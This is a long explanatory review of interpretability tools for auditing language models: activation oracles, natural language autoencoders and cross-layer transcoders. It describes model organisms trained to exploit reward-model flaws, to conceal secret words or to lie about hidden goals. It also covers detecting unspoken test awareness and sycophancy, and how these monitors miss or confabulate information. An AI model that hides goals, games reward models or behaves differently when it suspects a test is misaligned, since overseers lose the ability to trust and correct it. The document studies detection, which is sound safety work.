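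This is only partly convincing. The scoring guide gives 3 points for identifying the subject and hinting that something is off about it, and 4 for also saying that the training was unsafe. The models still gave bad advice on the subject they were trained on, so an agent could have learned the subject from the oracle and then found the bad advice by asking the model about it. The experiment shows that the oracle can point an auditor towards the right subject, but not that it can detect that a model has become harmful.

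### More data or more varied data?

Karvonen and colleagues compared four stages of training: the untrained model, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions, one also trained on classification, and the full oracle. They evaluated each on 12 combinations of model and test. The tests included the secret-keeping tasks, yes-or-no questions from seven datasets they had left out of training, and questions about fictional people whom a model knew only from fine-tuning. The full oracle was best in ten combinations and within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

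Oracles trained only on system-prompt questions came within the margin of error of the best earlier white-box methods on all three secrets, but their accuracy varied more with the learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes). On gender, accuracy was 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. With the full data, most learning rates gave similar results.

Each stage added examples as well as new tasks, so either could explain the improvement. To separate the two, the team trained three oracles for Qwen3-8B:

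| Training data | Questions with answers | Predicting nearby text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and classification | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| All three tasks, reduced | 160,000 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| All three tasks, full | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

The reduced mixture beat the first oracle on most measures, even though the tests required answering questions and it had 60% fewer examples of doing so. This suggests that replacing questions with text prediction helped at a fixed mixture size. The full mixture, which had more of everything, did best overall.

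Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the diversity and quantity of training data both matter. The evidence for quantity is straightforward, but the evidence for diversity comes from one model and one added task, text prediction. Text prediction may be unusually good training for reading activations. If so, an oracle trained on an equally varied set of tasks without it might not improve. Testing this would require replacing text prediction with other tasks while keeping the total amount of training data the same.

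### Confident answers

Oracles often guess wrongly, and their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. Their training data doesn't teach them to express uncertainty, so an oracle asked for a secret word will name one whether or not the activations contain it. A developer can set a threshold on a probe's scores and count the false alarms, even if the scores are badly calibrated, but an oracle's answer comes with no score. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports what an outside team found when it tried oracles on a range of safety-relevant tasks.

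An oracle also answers only the question it is asked. Anthropic's summary contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, which in principle break down the whole activation and could reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

The most serious concern in the summary is that oracles may be too capable. Suppose a model has picked up several clues about a user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice at predicting where people come from could combine the clues itself and answer "Irish". That might be true of the user, but it would misreport what the model had concluded. A linear probe can make a similar mistake, but it can only add the clues up, whereas an oracle can reason about them using nearly all the layers of a language model.

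## How can one tell whether an oracle read the activations or guessed?

An oracle can answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the target model's internal state. One is text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. Oracles are probably good at this, because most of their training examples involve recovering nearby text.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge, as Patchscopes may have done when it named companies' chief executives. Some answers are so vague that they can hardly be wrong. For example, "The model is unsure about its calculation" fits almost any point where a model changes its answer.

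### How far the text alone can go

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues reran six tasks that earlier researchers had used to test Patchscopes and LatentQA, such as naming a country's currency or the company behind a product. As a control, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the text and the question but no activations, and it answered correctly 64% of the time. A copy of the model trained on the LatentQA data to read activations also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%.

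Li and colleagues checked whether the trained reader could have relied on the text, since equal scores don't prove that it did. They trained another model to reconstruct the text from activations in layer 15. With the activations for every token, the reconstructions were almost word for word. With a single activation, they kept the general shape of a sentence but often lost the details. For example, a team's move to Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium. When Llama answered the questions from the full reconstructions alone, it again averaged 64%.

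Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turned text inversion into a standalone method. One model rebuilds a passage of up to 64 tokens from its last activation, and another answers questions using only the rebuilt passage, so an auditor can check whether the passage supports the answer. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. Some of the lead may be artificial, because Qwen3-32B both graded the answers and supplied the rewards for training the first model. But if inversion does this well, questions about what a text says can't show that an oracle reads anything beyond the text itself.

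### Facts that only the target model knows

A better test uses questions whose answers are in neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA for this purpose. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music, and fine-tuned a target model on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. They then ran the target model on "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the LatentQA reader about that person.

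The data come in three versions. For Llama, the table compares how often the reader named the right country with how often a model that saw only the text did.

| Version | Example | Reader | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0% | 0% |

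The reader seems to succeed on the original version, but a name like Mohammad Aziz strongly suggests a country. When the facts no longer matched the names, the reader's accuracy fell to between 0% and 8% across the six attributes. It got nothing right on the fantasy version, although the target model could complete 50% to 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute, when prompted directly.

The reader's mistakes suggest where its answers came from. When Li and colleagues scored its answers about the model trained on shuffled facts against the original facts instead, 94% of the countries were correct. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was from France, but a reader guessing from the name would answer Pakistan.

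They also tried the reverse, training the reader on the invented facts and giving it activations from a model that had never seen them. A reader relying only on those activations could not have recovered the facts, but this one gave answers that matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so luck explains some of the matches, but probably not all.

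The zero on the fantasy version is harder to interpret, because a model can know a fact without retrieving it while it processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna". On a larger version of the fantasy data, linear probes identified the attributes only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have contained much for an oracle to find.

Karvonen and colleagues later made their own shuffled version, with 100 people, to test activation oracles. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the full oracle. Often only three to five people shared a given answer, so always repeating one answer would score roughly 3% to 5%. These oracles therefore seem to have read only a little from the activations. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Versions of it with less varied training did about as well, so the broader training mixture doesn't explain its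 higher score. The target models' own knowledge was also fragile. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

### Identical words, different states

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on problems closer to those an auditor might face. They asked 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning, and a language model judged 49.4% of the replies vague or generic. Specific replies were often wrong. When the target model was counting the ways to arrange some plates, an oracle discussed the letters in "BANANA". When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, an oracle kept giving 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

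One of their tests rules out text inversion almost completely. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. They collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target's reasoning about both versions. An oracle that only recovers nearby words should respond identically to both copies of a fragment, while one that reads the model's state could tell them apart. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing, it reported that something was.

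This isn't conclusive evidence against the oracle, because the target model may not have detected the gap either, in which case its activations might not show that anything was missing. If a probe could distinguish the two copies, that would show that the oracle had missed information present in the activations.

In the sycophancy test, Qwen3-32B chose answer A to a dilemma but switched to B when the user hinted at a preference for B. Its written reasoning then defended B without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle separated sycophantic replies from the others with an AUROC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, which probably raised its score. There were also only ten prompts of each kind. If each prompt counts as one case, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about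 0.13, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the probe is better.

Oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Across roughly 2,300 such moments, about 10% of their explanations were correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text, which left about 5%.

Even in these successes, the oracle may have relied partly on nearby words. In one transcript, the target model used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391. The researchers replaced this with a check of the last digit but left unchanged the tokens whose activations the oracle received. The oracle's explanation changed correctly, but the phrase "units digit" now appeared immediately before those tokens. Across all 15 edited transcripts, whenever the oracle's explanation changed correctly, the new explanation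 repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

Shared knowledge made it hard to tell reading from guessing when the team asked whether Qwen was withholding information on topics censored in China, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. An ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it was given no activations, apparently because its training had weakened the model's censorship.

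The oracles did show some evidence of reading the activations on tasks closer to their training. One scored 45% at recovering the tokens before a passage of reasoning, compared with 19.5% for a model that saw the text of the passage. When choosing among four explanations for a change of approach, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a text-only model, though there were only 15 questions. An oracle also detected a weak "pirate" direction that the researchers added to the target's activations, before the output looked any different. Text inversion can't explain this result, but pirate personas appear in the oracles' training data, so it was a fairly easy case.

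Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every future evaluation include tasks on which text inversion can't help and a run without activations.

### Better tests and better training

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Jan Bauer, Celeste De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, responded that some of the poor results came from how researchers had scored the answers. Oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. Suppose an oracle is asked whether replies are sycophantic, and gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every sycophantic reply and 10% for every other reply. If half the replies are sycophantic, it will always answer "No" and be right half the time, yet its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On the team's own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but its AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate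 the two groups, was 0.83.

The two sycophancy tests draw on the same collection of dilemmas, but Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 instead of the 32-billion-parameter one. Jakkli and colleagues' 0.60 was already an AUROC, so a habit of answering "No" can't explain it. The 0.83 would be evidence that the oracle read the model's state only if it also exceeded the score of a model that sees only the text.

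Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues also support the advice to rank cases instead of using a fixed threshold. They tried an oracle on eight of their model organisms that deny having a hidden goal. The oracle separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, but on five of the eight it rated the lies as more likely honest than not, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed them.

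Another criticism is that earlier tests gave the oracle too few activations. On a task about why Qwen3-8B was about to change its approach, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which beat Qwen3-8B answering from the full text. But a longer window also gives the oracle more text to reconstruct, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the oracle is reading anything beyond that text.

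To discourage text inversion during training, Bauer and colleagues replaced the LatentQA questions with new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle to predict text that the target itself had written, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength at which those activations enter the oracle.

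They measured the results with AObench, a new set of 11 tasks. One gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Others measure vagueness, invented details and the ability to find a secret word. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.310 with the new questions alone and to 0.435 with all the changes. A combined score for avoiding invented or mistaken answers rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so vagueness remains a problem. The evidence for using several layers is mixed, since a workshop version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports no substantial benefit on downstream tasks.

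The most worrying result, reported in a footnote, comes from a model the team trained early in the project on the same objective as the oracle. It was given all the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. This is a stricter control than asking an untrained model, because the text-reading model gets the same training as the oracle. The team ran it only once and doesn't consider it strong evidence. If the result held across all tasks, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some information, or help to audit a fine-tuned model, but it would be no better at monitoring than a model that reads the text.

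### Which answers deserve trust?

Secret-word tests largely avoid these problems, since the word isn't in the text. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave the same prompts to 20 models, each with a different secret word. Without the activations, an oracle would get the same input for every secret, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time. The four oracles they tested found the word in 22% to 43% of cases, which is strong evidence that the oracles were reading the activations.

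*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies similar reasoning to another method that describes activations in words. The same text produced three different answers when run through three models with different secrets.

To judge which answers are right, an auditor can ask the same question repeatedly and trust only answers on which most of the samples agree. In a secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. The filter therefore kept correct answers for about 18% of all cases and discarded roughly three-fifths of the correct answers.

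Torrielli and colleagues compared this approach with several others, using 6,000 questions per oracle. Stated confidence is the oracle's own rating of its certainty from 0 to 100. Agreement is the share of 20 samples that gave the most common answer. Forced choice compares the probabilities of the 20 possible words instead of using free text. Each AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

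| Oracle | Correct, free text | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 59% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 55% | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help here. The Gemma-2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong. Agreement among sampled answers is much more informative, although it isn't always a good estimate of the probability that an answer is right. At the default sampling temperature, agreement differed from accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a better temperature.

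Forced choice works best because it removes competition from generic words. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.50, the correct word "moon" 0.20, and each of the other 19 candidates 0.01. In free text, it will most likely write "secret". Among the candidates alone, "moon" has a probability of 0.20/0.39, or 51%, far more than any other candidate. An oracle's probabilities therefore often contain more information than its written answer. But an auditor looking for an unknown secret won't have a list of 20 words that includes it.

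Agreement across samples also can't detect every kind of error. It helps when an oracle's guesses vary, but an oracle that relies on a stereotype may give the same wrong answer every time. For example, an oracle that places Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan because of his name could do so in 20 out of 20 samples.

### Secrets an oracle learns to overlook

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles became worse at reading a fine-tuned model after training on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy. They used the same training questions and answers for every oracle.

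For models trained only to give hints about their secret word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen recovered the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same one. When a model concealed both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse direct questions, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

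The information is still present when the oracle fails. Linear probes could identify the secret from the oracle's own activations with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word partly recovered. A plausible explanation is that the secret was present in every training activation but was never the answer to the training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

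The experiment covers five words and one base model, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are. They would be a particular problem for an auditor who retrains an oracle on a suspicious model to get more accurate readings, because the new oracle could fail to report a concept that runs through all of that model's activations. Repeated sampling might not help, since Bersia and Gaintseva found that these oracles often remained confident while favouring the wrong word.

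## Can a description be tested by rebuilding the activation from it?

Nobody has a list of what an activation contains, so there is nothing to check an oracle's answer against. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test that doesn't need such a list. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must have carried.

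They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English text instead of a list of feature strengths. The team worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

### Training the two models

The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is a copy of the target model. It receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, much as an oracle does. The reconstructor is a copy without the layers above the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and constant vector turn its own activation at the last token into an estimate, r, of the original activation, h. The researchers scaled all activations to length 1 and trained both models to minimise

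loss = average of ‖h − r‖²

They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, m:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − r‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

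This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text that broke off at random points and listed the four or five things a language model would most likely be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The lists are guesses based on the text, so the verbaliser starts out imitating a reader of the text.

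In the main stage of training, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because it has a text and a known target. The error can't pass back through the verbaliser's sampled words, so the researchers trained the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to better reconstructions. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's initial style helped keep the text readable. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

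The method takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. The description of a single activation can be about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five sets of questions with known answers. In one set, a black square marked either the correct option in every multiple-choice question or a wrong option in every one, and the description had to reveal which. Scores improved during training, but sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on classification questions. The researchers acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five sets, so the tests don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond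 the text.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. The activations apparently contained information that Qwen couldn't report when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this.

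They also made the black-square test harder. Qwen saw 30 questions with the square on the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the description had to show whether the square had misled it. That depends on what Qwen would have answered without the square. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training. On two other tests, recognising a book's period and naming a technique that could have solved a maths problem, scores rose early, then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

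Tests with secret words give clearer evidence that NLAs read more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied NLAs trained on four ordinary models, unchanged, to 12 versions fine-tuned to conceal a word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbalisers had not been trained on the fine-tuned models, so the word must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned models, so auditors might not need to train a new NLA for each version.

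### Audits of Claude

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

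It is harder to tell whether Claude suspects that it is being tested without saying so, which matters because it might behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, reports that 26% of responses were flagged on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations. Checking 50 descriptions per response makes false alarms more likely, so the differences between settings are more informative than the percentages.

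The measure also responded as expected when the researchers intervened, rising when they added a direction for "being tested" to Claude's activations and falling when they subtracted it. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The objection is reasonable, because one of the descriptions counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which could mean only that Claude recognised the format. Formatting alone is a less likely explanation for the effect of the added direction, which came from a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing. But the experiment doesn't establish that Claude believed it was being tested.

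Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of odd habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

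This result is harder to interpret than the secret-word result because the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions could have come from what it had already learned about the supposed flaws rather than from the activations. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters when judging whether the description was true of that particular activation. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

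### What does a good reconstruction show?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

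The descriptions often contain false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from Anthropic's four released NLAs against the source texts. They also gave a language model only the description and asked it to answer questions about the text and to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

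| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text | True continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions can be useful despite these errors because a false detail may still carry information. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man called Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained invented names instead, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell, but they still indicate that the text is about somebody's real name.

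Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped that reconstruction would discourage invented claims. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the pattern was noisy. False claims also helped reconstruction more when they were related to the text. In their Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

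*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether slightly altering a description makes the reconstructed activation less accurate. Denamganaï gave pairs of descriptions to the reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B and checked which one produced an activation closer to the original. The original description did better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It did better in only 60.2% of comparisons with versions that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%).

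The geometry helps explain this. The rebuilt activation is already about 22 degrees away from the original. Changing one word in the description moves it by only about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error grows by less than a tenth of a degree. Rewording a description without changing its meaning increased the error far more than a single false claim did.

Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, but the table gives good reason to doubt this for Qwen2.5-7B. Some comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no right answer. The 60.2% is therefore weak evidence about how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

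A training experiment that Denamganaï describes avoids this problem. Researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another from deliberately implausible initial descriptions. Their final FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. During reinforcement learning, the ordinary NLA's share had fallen from 21%, while the other's had risen from 0.08%. The results come from one small model and an automated judge, but they show that an NLA can reach a high FVE with descriptions that are almost entirely wrong.

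One likely reason is that a few correct details are enough to rebuild much of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, on the website Neuronpedia, that descriptions from the released NLAs have three paragraphs, the last about the token itself. A correct last paragraph might account for much of the score, leaving the claims in the other two largely untested.

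### Testing a description by editing it

The reconstructor also makes it possible to intervene. In one experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation:

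h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (r_edited − r_original)/‖r_edited − r_original‖

α sets the strength of the change. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may work like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The experiment would then show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into an effective intervention, but not that the original sentence correctly described what Claude represented. This is still a better test than reconstruction alone, because an edit based on a description unrelated to the model's choice would be unlikely to have the predicted effect.

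### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues identify another limitation of scoring a single reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Describing it as horizontal rules out two of these options, but the other two average to zero, which was already the best guess without the description. The expected squared error stays the same, so the description earns no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. On three open models, it kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, but it still doesn't check claims against the text.

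Bazzani and Mossing added such a check by having Claude reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mostly because they became vague. Using it only in a short phase at the end worked better, improving accuracy with little loss on other tests except sensitivity to added concepts. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, a post on LessWrong, also reports that a reward for exact matches with the text made descriptions of Qwen 3.6-27B more truthful. These rewards can only be used to check claims about the text. They can't directly reward a true account of what the model intends, because nobody has the right answers to compare it with.

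### Reading without a question

An NLA's main advantage over an oracle is that it needs no question. Someone investigating Claude's replies in Russian would probably not have asked whether the model mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker, and asking an oracle would have suggested the answer. Descriptions that mention Russian unprompted, across many tokens, are better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important ones by other methods.

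However, the reader can't choose what the description covers. The verbaliser learns to mention whatever helps reconstruction, and something important for safety may account for very little of an activation's variance. If a hidden goal accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the FVE by at most about 0.01. A description that doesn't mention a hidden goal is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't have one.

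Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by fine-tuning NLA verbalisers to answer questions. The resulting oracles did better than oracles with no earlier training on activations. But training oracles first to recover nearby text often worked about as well, and it is simpler and takes less compute.

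## How is an attribution graph computed?

Attribution graphs are used to trace how a model got from one activation to the next, for one prompt and one output at a time. Probes, oracles and natural language autoencoders describe only what an activation contains. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic used for the Dallas graph. The researchers developed it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. The method replaces the parts of a model that are hard to trace with a more interpretable imitation, then calculates how much each piece of the imitation contributes to the next.

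### Why not use sparse autoencoders?

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer and another feature just after it. The layer has thousands of neurons, and each feature typically involves many of them. Each neuron also applies a nonlinear function, so its response to the surname feature depends on what else is in the activation. With ReLU, for example, increasing a neuron's input by 2 raises its output by 2 if the input was 1, but leaves the output at 0 if the input was −3.

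A measurement on one prompt therefore can't show how the two features are connected in general, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). It might show that the surname feature activates the later one, but not whether English surnames would activate it in another text.

Their solution was the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input, x, and predicts the MLP's output:

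z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to that strength. As with a sparse autoencoder, a training penalty keeps most feature strengths, z, at zero.

The transcoder takes over the MLP's nonlinear step, which makes the link between features in different layers simple. At a single token, and leaving attention aside, a source feature contributes

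strength of source × (decoder vector of source · encoder vector of target)

to the input of a target feature in a later layer. The dot product is fixed once training ends, and only the strength depends on the prompt.

Transcoders would be of little use if their features were harder to understand than those of sparse autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features. This small sample gives no sign that transcoder features are less interpretable.

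### Features that write to several layers

Training a separate transcoder for each layer tends to produce repetitive graphs. With the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues got a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. One reason may be that residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying old information or newer information will outweigh it.

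A cross-layer transcoder can represent such a chain with one feature. The feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If (ℓ) marks the layer, the feature activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream and E(ℓ) is the matrix of encoder vectors. JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

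ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

D(1→ℓ) is the matrix of decoder vectors that layer-1 features use to write to layer ℓ, and so on.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. If y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, they are

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

In the sparsity loss, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The researchers choose the constants c and λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. As its input grows from zero, tanh rises from zero and levels off at one. If the quantity in brackets is 2, tanh is 0.96, and doubling the activation raises it only to 0.999. The penalty therefore depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are. Without ‖Dᵢ‖, training could reduce the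 penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active at each token. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active.

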